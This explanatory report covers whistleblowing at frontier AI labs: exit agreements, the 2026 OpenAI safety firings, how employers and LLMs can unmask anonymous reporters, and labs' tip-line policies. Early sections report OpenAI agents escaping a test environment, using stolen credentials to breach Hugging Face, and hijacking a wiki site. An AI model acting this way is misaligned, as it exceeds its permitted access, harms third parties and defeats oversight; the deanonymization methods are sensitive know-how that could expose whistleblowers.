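# Reporting dangers from inside AI labs without exposing the reporter

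## What do AI lab insiders know, and what happens when they tell?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the work that affects public safety happens inside these companies before a product is released. Staff train the model, measure what it can do, try to make it misbehave, and guard its files against theft. Some of them come to believe that their employer is creating a danger it has not admitted, and a few become whistleblowers by telling someone who could act on it. The danger they report often breaks no law. They may also find it hard to stay anonymous, because the teams that know about the danger are small and the employer's computers record who opened which file.

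### What insiders see first

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. In their invented example, a company trains a model that beats its competitors, and a routine internal test then shows that a user can get the model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think a user could easily get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. Outsiders see the launch and a reassuring summary, but the employees know what the test found and that the safeguards are weak.

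*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instruction, hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months but did not disclose the incident until independent researchers revealed it. Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without inside help, but here they did so long after insiders could have told them.

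The best-known incident of the year became public in July, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, takes this account from a letter by members of the US House of Representatives, who cite *The New York Times*. If it is accurate, the warning reached people with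 the power to act, but it did not prevent the breach. The lawmakers say OpenAI left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from their group's leader.

Insiders can also be wrong. An engineer on one team may not know that another team has already fixed the fault, and a worrying test result may have an ordinary explanation. Companies have real secrets to protect as well. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

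### Who tells, whom they tell, and what it can cost

The word "insider" covers anyone with non-public knowledge of a lab's systems. Current employees usually see the most and have the most to lose. Former employees no longer have a job at stake, but they may still own part of the company and remain under contracts they signed on leaving. Contractors see less, and a lab can decline to renew their contracts. Outside red-teamers attack or probe a model to find what harm it can do. A lab may give them access to an unreleased model, and they depend on the lab's goodwill for access to the next one.

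An insider may report to a company officer, a regulator, a journalist, a lawyer or a nonprofit. An officer can halt a test the same afternoon but works for the employer. A regulator may have legal powers without the staff to understand the problem, while a journalist can publish but cannot force anyone to act. The choice of recipient also affects whether the law protects the insider.

Retaliation means any penalty for reporting. Its visible forms are dismissal and lawsuits, but a company can also take back an employee's equity (their ownership stake) or quietly keep them off projects with interesting information. This exclusion is hard to prove because managers often reassign people for ordinary reasons.

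Many insiders nonetheless speak under their own names. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. These were statements of opinion, which people can make without revealing anything confidential. It is riskier to disclose a specific fact that the company has chosen to keep private, such as a test result, a security flaw or an incident.

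### The 2024 exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad promises of silence. According to Bullock and Arnold, the terms would have barred former employees from ever criticising the company, even if they relied only on public facts. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned. Signatories also could not mention the agreements, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

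A company can dismiss someone for talking only after it finds out who talked. But the exit agreement bound OpenAI employees as they left, before they had said anything, so it could deter them without the company identifying a leaker. Anonymity would have only partly solved this, because a former employee who broke the agreement anonymously could still have lost their equity if they were later identified.

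OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. Bullock and Arnold think this did not fix the underlying problem, because the law still allowed other labs to propose such terms. They add that a company might well lose if it tried to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet.

A few weeks after the news, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," they wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to tolerate open criticism so long as it exposed no trade secrets. They also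 asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Finally, they asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. If a company runs its own hotline, callers have to trust its promise not to trace them, so their anonymity isn't verifiable.

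Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, a commentary from the same month, discusses the letter alongside an earlier dispute at the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. The main official charge against Aschenbrenner concerned a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months before. By his account, relayed in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about security. This is one party's recollection, and the only support offered is weak: Zvi had seen no denial of it at the time. In both this dispute and another two years later, the company pointed to a breach of its information rules, while the employee pointed to a warning about safety.

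### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October.

OpenAI's position has been consistent and short on detail. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns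 and said that it does not dismiss people for doing so (AFP, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). In the same statement, it praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It told *Fortune*, Forlini's magazine, that there was a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations by the three. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to the outside organisation that had investigated it.

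That organisation was METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Korbak had been its technical point of contact at OpenAI. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says he was told verbally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies for it as the work went on.

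Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email, and that her case had nothing to do with outside evaluators. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access once she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

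The letter defends Balesni but does not state any accusation against him. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can inspect the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues write that he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

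Other suspicions fell on all three. On 1 September, the technology news site *The Information* had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised worries over monitoring. The three deny being its source and say the article damaged their own work. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. Constantin reports that OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

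There is little public dispute that at least Korbak and Balesni had contact with outsiders, which their jobs required, but the two sides disagree about what was permitted. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the norms were still forming and became stricter afterwards. The policies in force in September and the messages themselves would do much to settle the matter, but by 9 October OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons. Nolan cites a *Bloomberg* report that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and cautions that it may have had no bearing on the safety incidents. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break an information rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who have become inconvenient. No public evidence shows that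 either happened here.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

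The three were whistleblowers only in a loose sense, if at all. They were named staff dealing with outside evaluators, and OpenAI itself had brought in the one Korbak dealt with. None of them is known to have sent an anonymous report, so their case is little help in judging how well an anonymous channel would have worked. It is more useful for judging what their colleagues may now expect. The three wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The evidence for this chilling effect is their own testimony, and they have an obvious stake in it. But whoever was right, employees can see that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs and that the company withheld its specific reasons from the public.

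### Keeping a name out of it

An employee who draws that lesson may still want to report without their name attached. People use "anonymous" both for true anonymity, where nobody, including the recipient, knows who made the report, and for confidentiality, where the recipient knows but promises not to say. A journalist who meets a source in a café and keeps the name out of the article is offering confidentiality. This lets the journalist check that the source works at the lab and ask follow-up questions. But a court may order the recipient to talk, and a thief may copy the recipient's notes. Anonymity removes those dangers, but it also removes most of the recipient's ways to check the source.

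How much protection anonymity gives depends on the anonymity set, the group of people any one of whom could have made the report. The unnamed signatories of the Right to Warn letter identified themselves only as current or former OpenAI employees, so each had a large anonymity set. A report about one particular test can have a much smaller one. If forty people could open the results but only eight of them knew a detail in the report, the set is those eight. An employer that suspected them equally would see a one-in-eight chance that any given person was the author, but suspicion is seldom equal. If two of the eight had argued against the test in meetings, the employer would look at them first. It could retaliate without being certain who the author was, for example by keeping both of them off the next project.

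Metadata is information about a message or file other than its content, such as who sent it, when, from which device, and who had opened the document beforehand. It can expose a person even if nobody reads the message. The reported phone checks at OpenAI, for example, are said to have revealed two pieces of metadata, the name of a contact and the fact that a deletion timer was on.

Public-key encryption protects the content of a message. The recipient's software generates two mathematically linked keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The recipient publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. This lets an insider write secretly to a newspaper or regulator without first meeting anyone there to agree on a password. The insider has to check that the published key belongs to the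 recipient, since an impostor could publish one too.

Encryption of this kind leaves much exposed. Someone watching the network may still see that a lab employee contacted a newspaper at 11.40 on a Tuesday night and sent a large file. Encryption doesn't protect a message once it is open at either end, so a person holding the sender's unlocked phone can read whatever the sender can. It also doesn't hide the sender from the recipient, who may find a name in the message.

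### Four questions to ask of any channel

An insider choosing how to report first needs to know whom each channel hides their name from. Besides the employer, these may include the recipient, the company that carries the message, a court, and hackers who break into the recipient's files. A channel that hides the name well from one of them can fail completely against another.

Anonymity also makes a report less credible. The recipient has to consider that the sender may be a prankster, a competitor, or an employee with a grudge and incomplete information. METR did not have this problem with Korbak, because OpenAI had put him forward as its contact. The recipient of an anonymous report needs some other reason to believe it.

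Channels also differ in how much detail they carry, from a count of how many people on a team are worried to a full set of documents. A regulator or board needs detail to act, but each added detail can shrink the group of people who could be the reporter. At an AI lab, the details may also be dangerous themselves, because a precise account of how a model helps with a cyberattack would be useful to an attacker who obtained it.

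Some reporting methods hide each person's answer among many others, and some hold a report back until a second one matches it. Both need other people to take part, so they may not work for a lone reporter, such as the only person on a team of five who understood what a failed test meant.

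## How is an anonymous reporter identified?

An employer trying to identify an anonymous reporter can start by listing everyone who could have known what the report contained, then cross off names until one or two are left. It rarely has to intercept the report, and most of the records it needs are already on its own computers. Police forces, foreign intelligence services and criminal groups start with less information, but some of them can seize a journalist's phone or break into a regulator's files, which an employer can't do.

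### Records the employer already holds

Document systems usually record which account opened, copied or printed a file, and when. If an anonymous report cites a test result stored in one folder, the employer can use that folder's access log to make a first list of suspects. Records from work laptops and the office network can help the employer shorten the list. Monitoring software on a laptop can record web searches, files copied to a memory stick and the contents of the screen. Network records show which outside servers each machine contacted.

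Timing further narrows the list of possible reporters. If a regulator phones a lab on Thursday about a result that staff first saw on Monday, only people who opened the file in those three days stay on the list. Someone who opened it late on Tuesday night without a work-related reason moves to the top.

An employer that expects a leak can also give each reader a slightly different copy. Two possible wordings in each of four places make 16 versions, enough for twelve readers to have one each. If a journalist prints the altered sentences word for word, the employer can look up whose copy they came from. Many colour laser printers also mark every page with tiny yellow dots that encode the date, the time and the machine.

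Some reports give their author away by their content alone, for example by repeating a remark from a meeting of five people. Trying to hide can also draw attention. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) studied how whistleblowers get caught and criticised the advice that newspapers give to sources. It points out that if only six people have access to a document, it may be unwise for one of them to use the encrypted app Signal when the other five never do.

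Labs have good reasons to record who opens which files. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and can try to strip out its safeguards. An early sign of theft, whether by an employee or by an outsider with an employee's password, may be an account opening files its owner doesn't need for work. The July break-in at Hugging Face is another reason to keep logs, since a lab needs them to reconstruct what its own agents did. But security staff can use the same logs to look up who read a particular test report.

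People who help whistleblowers suspect that companies also watch for leaks deliberately. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, quotes Jennifer Gibson, who co-founded a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in tech and government. She thinks the lesson the industry took from Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents, was to "lock down our information better and surveil our employees better". Gibson hears mainly from worried employees, so she sees mainly one side. Her nonprofit repeatedly tells users never to contact it from a work device.

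### Reality Winner, 2017

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at a US government facility in Georgia, sent the news site *The Intercept* a top-secret National Security Agency report on a Russian military hacking campaign against US voting systems. The agency's computers had recorded the key steps before anyone there knew of a leak. According to a warrant affidavit quoted in emptywheel's *Maddow’s Forgery and Mistaken Timing*, Winner searched the classified system on 9 May, four days after the report came out, then found and printed it. She printed no other intelligence report that month. A few days later she mailed the pages.

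On 30 May the news site told the agency that it had the document and supplied a copy. Garrick (2017), the FBI agent on the case, wrote in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency alerted the FBI on 1 June and audited its own records. Six people had printed the report. The auditors checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the news site. On 3 June Garrick spoke to her at home, and she admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and mailing it. The FBI arrested her that day, two days before the site published its story.

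The document travelled by post, so nobody had to break any encryption. Gizmodo reports that the emails that singled Winner out concerned a podcast and that she had used a personal account. They mattered only because the print log had already cut the suspects to six. The agency didn't need a court's permission to search its own systems, but the FBI needed a warrant to go further. The United States District Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017) covered Winner's home, car and person.

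Looking up a safe reporting channel can also leave a record. The exhibits in *The United States of America v Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), the transcript of a later hearing, include excerpts of web history and a screenshot of sites running SecureDrop, software that sources can use to send documents to journalists.

The journalists made mistakes, and people still argue over how much these mattered. According to the warrant, as *Gizmodo* describes it, a reporter showed the document to another government contractor to check whether it was real, and mentioned that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, Georgia. Winner lived in Augusta. The contractor told the reporter the document was fake, then reported the conversation to the government. Barton Gellman, a journalist who had covered the Snowden leaks, called the site's handling of the document a "catastrophic failure of source protection". Fortune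 (2017) quoted him but judged that the traces on work computers were a far bigger giveaway than the printer dots.

The Intercept (2017) admitted that its practices had fallen short of its own standards, but The Intercept (2020) denied that its errors were the reason Winner was caught. The site has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Garrick's account mostly supports it. The list of six came from the agency's own records, and he never mentions the dots. Still, the errors did make the search easier. The creased copy let the agency narrow its search to people who had printed the report, probably a smaller group than those who had read it. When a court sentenced Winner to 63 months in prison, The Intercept (2018) wrote that the government had used "multiple methods" to find her.

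### Getting the name from the recipient

An investigator can also identify a reporter through the recipient, if the recipient knows the reporter's name or keeps messages that point to it. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of *Washington Post* journalist Hannah Natanson and took her phone, two laptops and a digital watch. They were investigating a contractor suspected of leaking classified material, and the government said Natanson was not a target. The nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation filed a complaint against the prosecutor, citing a *New York Times* report that he had not told the judge about a 1980 law limiting searches for journalists' material. In February the judge barred the Justice Department from searching the devices but refused to order their return. Natanson had earlier described calls from 1,169 federal workers, so a search aimed at one suspected source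 could have exposed many unrelated ones.

An AI company has to go through the legal system to get the records of a newsroom that received a report. It can sue and ask a judge to order the newsroom to hand them over, or it can report a suspected theft of trade secrets and leave the search to prosecutors. A foreign intelligence service or a capable criminal group can break into the newsroom's files instead. These intruders may have little interest in punishing the reporter, but they could use the secret report to blackmail someone who may also have access to the AI lab's model weights.

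The table sorts the routes by who can use them. Privacy and employment laws differ between countries and may restrict what an employer does with its own records.

| Route | Employer | Court order | Foreign service or criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-access logs | Yes | Not needed by the employer | Only after breaking into the lab |
| Work devices and networks | Yes | Usually needed for a personal phone or home connection, unless the employee hands it over | Yes, with spyware |
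| Marked copies | Yes | Not needed | Rarely, as it does not issue the documents |
| Timing | Yes, within its own systems | Needed for records held by phone and internet companies | Yes, if it can watch the network |
| Writing style | Yes, using staff emails | Not needed | Yes, using public writing |
| Facts few people knew | Yes | Not needed | Only if it learns who worked on what |
| The recipient's records | Only with the recipient's consent or a court's help | Needed if the recipient refuses | Yes, by hacking |

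### Recognising the author from the text

Software can compare an unsigned text with people's habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation. Whether this identifies the writer depends heavily on what writing samples the investigator has.

An employer can compare an anonymous report with years of staff email. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested this kind of comparison on messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose staff email is now a standard research collection. Their program learned which short runs of letters and words each of 20 employees favoured, then attributed 80 further emails to them. It was right 94% of the time, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 85% once the researchers removed sign-off names and quoted text. The test was small, and the true author was always one of the 20, but a lab with a short list of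 suspects would be in much the same position.

Some employers may acquire such software for another purpose. Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, modelled the styles of individual Enron employees to catch impostors writing from stolen accounts. He judged the models practical to add to commercial email security systems.

Weaker language models are bad at identifying authors when they have no samples of the candidates' writing. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models a blog post and a bare list of author labels. The best result was 43% with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, little better than guessing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) built an agent on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and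 had it list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author 1.2% of the time, which rose to 78% when the agent had a prepared database of authors and their writing.

The strongest models of late 2026 can often identify a writer without being given samples of their writing, probably because they were trained on a great deal of signed writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested them on 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020. AI labs hire the same sort of people. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Given a single review, with no web access and no list of names, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. When the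 researchers added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, in a test on a sample of 2,000 reviews, accuracy rose to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

An investigator who believed every answer from such a model would often accuse the wrong person. But Fable 5.2 also gives a confidence level, and on recent public texts it was right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more. It gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of all its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model that anyone can download, did so in 5.1% of its answers, and it named the right ICML reviewer only 5% of the time.

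Some reporters are much easier to identify than others. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each reviewer's name. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown and 76% of those by people it rated as most familiar. An outsider with a chatbot is therefore more likely to identify a well-published safety researcher than to identify a contractor who has never published anything. The model also identified longer texts more often. Among short stories and novel excerpts, it named the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group held only about thirty texts.

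Subject matter can also point to the author, whatever the writing style. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model only the titles and abstracts of research papers and asked it to choose among five experts on similar topics. It ranked the true author first 42% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but each was tested on only five papers, so their result is a poor guide to how well people can do this.

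An agent that can search the web can use biographical details too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran one on interviews in which 33 scientists described their research anonymously. By the researchers' own checking, it identified nine correctly, got two wrong and gave no name for the rest. It also correctly identified 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so the users were probably less careful than someone trying to hide.

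In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 professional profiles against about 89,000 forum accounts. They found 45% of the true matches while keeping 99% of their proposed matches correct. An insider who complains about work under a pseudonym may therefore be easier to find than one who writes a single report.

The obvious defence is to have an AI model rewrite the text, which disguises a writer's style better than their subject matter. In Malik and Awan's Enron test, heavy rewriting cut the first program's accuracy from 94% to 65%, and cut the accuracy of a second program, which relied more on style, from 71% to 19%. But when they rewrote news articles by journalists who each covered a fixed subject, the second program's accuracy fell only from 71% to 70%. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that rewriting cut the share of private peer reviews that two models could attribute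 from about 41% to 15%, while for research papers the better model's share fell only from 35% to 31%.

None of these experiments used real whistleblower reports, which may be shorter or more formal than the texts tested. But a report about one lab's test is likely to resemble the journalists' articles, because only a few people could write knowledgeably about it. Rewriting also carries a risk specific to the AI industry, since an OpenAI employee who pasted a draft into ChatGPT would be sending it to OpenAI's servers.

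### Twelve readers and one objector

Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence of who the reporter is. Suppose twelve people at a lab open a test report, and a regulator then receives an anonymous account of it. With no other evidence, the employer should give each of the twelve a one-in-twelve chance, or about 8%, of having written the account.

One of them had already objected to the test internally. If the employer judges that person ten times as likely to have reported as any one colleague, it can give the objector a weight of 10 and the other eleven a weight of 1 each, for a total of 21. Suspicion of the objector rises to 10/21, or 48%, and suspicion of each colleague falls to 1/21, just under 5%. If the employer then compares writing styles and judges that the objector would be three times as likely as any one colleague to write in the text's style, the objector's weight becomes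 30 and suspicion of them rises to 30/41, or 73%.

The factor of ten is the employer's guess, and it may be a bad one. Even if it is right, a 48% probability means the objector is slightly more likely not to have written the report. If the employer acted on that suspicion and one of the other eleven had written it, the objector would have been punished for speaking up openly.

Even if the reporter used an encrypted app, a network that hides the sender's address or an unsigned letter, the employer would still have the same twelve names and the same reasons to suspect one of them. Hiding how the report was sent can keep other clues from the employer, such as a logged visit to the regulator's website, but it can't remove the clues in the report itself. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found the same problem in cases published by a British whistleblowing charity. The group that knew about the wrongdoing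 was usually small and sometimes a single person, and in such cases, they write, "anonymity technologies aren't going to be much help".

A larger group would help. If the objector had reported only what 200 people at the lab knew, the same tenfold suspicion would give a probability of 10/209, or just under 5%. But the objector would have to leave out everything that only the twelve readers knew.

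## What does an anonymous tip line protect?

A tip line is a telephone, web or mail channel that accepts reports without a name. Most large companies have one, and several AI labs now do too. A well-run line keeps the reporter's name, phone number and internet address from the employer. But the employer usually receives the report itself, so it can still check its own list of who knew the facts in it.

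### One report from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab believes managers left a bad test result out of a safety summary. The lab pays an outside operator to run its tip line, and the engineer opens the operator's website at home on a personal phone.

On the site, the engineer enters what happened, when, who took part and how they know, and can leave the name box empty. The operator's server still receives the phone's internet address, as any website's does, and the engineer has to trust the operator to discard it or at least keep it from the lab. The lab would see the visit to the site only if the engineer used a work device or the office network. An engineer who calls instead speaks to one of the operator's staff, who types up a summary, so the lab never hears the engineer's voice.

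Once the engineer submits the form, the operator's site shows a case number and asks for a password. Together they open a mailbox where the lab can leave questions and the engineer can answer without giving an email address. The conversation ends if the engineer loses this login, and a colleague who finds it on a note in the engineer's desk will know who wrote the report.

The operator then sends the report to someone the lab has chosen, often in its compliance department, which checks that staff follow the law and company rules. This person decides how serious the report is and who should look into it, a step called triage. At a small lab, they may be able to identify the author from the report alone, particularly if the engineer answered "how do you know?" with "I ran the test".

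Next, an investigator collects the test records and interviews the people who worked on the summary. Every interviewee learns that someone complained and can roughly infer the subject from the questions. The managers under suspicion may remember who objected at the time. The engineer will probably be interviewed too, and must then either pretend to know nothing about the complaint or give up anonymity.

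The investigator also uses the mailbox, perhaps to ask whether the reporter attended the meeting where the managers agreed on the summary. A "yes" would narrow the possible reporters to the people in the room. The reporter can decline to answer, but the investigator may then close the case for lack of evidence.

When the case ends, the lab posts the outcome in the mailbox, where the engineer can read it fairly safely. But if the engineer is unhappy with the outcome and complains again in person, the lab can easily match the two complaints.

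Hiring an outside operator to run the tip line mainly stops a curious executive from looking up the call records. A court could still order the operator to hand over whatever it kept, and hackers could steal it.

### Barclays hunts for a letter-writer

In June 2016 the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter, ostensibly from a shareholder, about a senior employee it had recently recruited. Some of the allegations concerned the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley, in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the letter. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, but he asked again in July because, according to the bank, he believed he now had clearance. The security team got help from an American law-enforcement agency but still failed to identify the author.

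The board learned of the search early in 2017, after an employee raised concerns about the bank's whistleblowing programme. In May 2018, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley £642,430. They found that he had a conflict of interest, should have kept his distance from the letter, and failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. That December, New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million.

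The fine may deter other executives, but it came almost two years after the search. In the meantime, the author was protected because a posted letter leaves few traces. An AI lab's chief executive who wanted to know who had reported a test result could start with the lab's access logs and would not need the police.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets anyone working for the company report an AI safety concern to its Compliance team or through its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. Compliance manages the line and can use it to ask the reporter questions.

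OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This is plausible because an outside provider runs the line, but staff can't verify it. The promise also doesn't cover the content of the report, which Compliance reads and shares with subject experts.

OpenAI treats a safety concern differently from misconduct such as fraud or harassment. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then refer the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the decision is already in the right hands. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the reporter when the review ends but sets no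 deadline for finishing it. The engineer with the missing test result might therefore do better to report the omission as misconduct, if it broke a company policy.

OpenAI's list of misconduct also includes leaks to the media, other unauthorised disclosures and the use of unapproved communication channels. Its security staff are among those who may investigate it, so the same team could be handling one employee's complaint and looking for another who leaked.

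OpenAI staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company first, and it promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. These authorities are government bodies, such as regulators, police and Congress, and don't include independent evaluators like METR. This gap may matter to people in jobs like Mikita Balesni's. Balesni says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

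The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Germany that Karl Koch helps run, advises AI insiders and presses labs to publish their policies. It reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. Its main worry was that reports went through the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same objection and added that these lawyers would also represent the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

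In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that the new version at least partly meets eight of the 13 recommendations, in particular by giving Compliance the central role. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives. It found no way to appeal an outcome and no figures on how often people use the line. OpenAI promises to seek consent before sharing details that could identify a reporter, but only in an appendix for the European Union. AIWI also doubts that American staff could enforce the ban on retaliation in court where no statute backs it, because US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will. OpenAI replied that it had already begun revising the policy when AIWI's findings arrived.

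### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing its models as they become more dangerous. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a company that runs tip lines for thousands of employers. The reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president.

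The report goes to an officer who can understand it and act on it quickly. But the officer helps run the company and is responsible for the rules that the reporter says someone has broken. The policy also doesn't cover an employee's concern that the rules themselves are too weak. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* web page describes a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but mentions anonymity only for the channel for reporting breaches. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published when AIWI wrote. AIWI was also unsure how far the policy covers outside research partners, which would matter to a red-teamer.

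Other labs disclose less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, though Google's general code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns. Google told the institute that its policy allows anonymous reports. Meta said it was developing a new procedure for reporting AI risks, with optional anonymity. All reports under it would reach Meta's Chief AI Officer, who may well run the work the reporter is worried about. Mistral, a French lab, says it has an anonymous channel but has not published the policy behind it. The institute did not find any policy at the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Z.ai.

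The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored above 1. The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides it, and a 10 there would raise its average to about 5.6. It matters more that every company scored 0 for measuring how well its system works and for having a clear rule on when it deletes reports. The institute gave a 0 wherever it found no information, so some labs may do these things privately. If a lab never deletes reports, someone could use the writing samples and other clues in them to identify a reporter years later.

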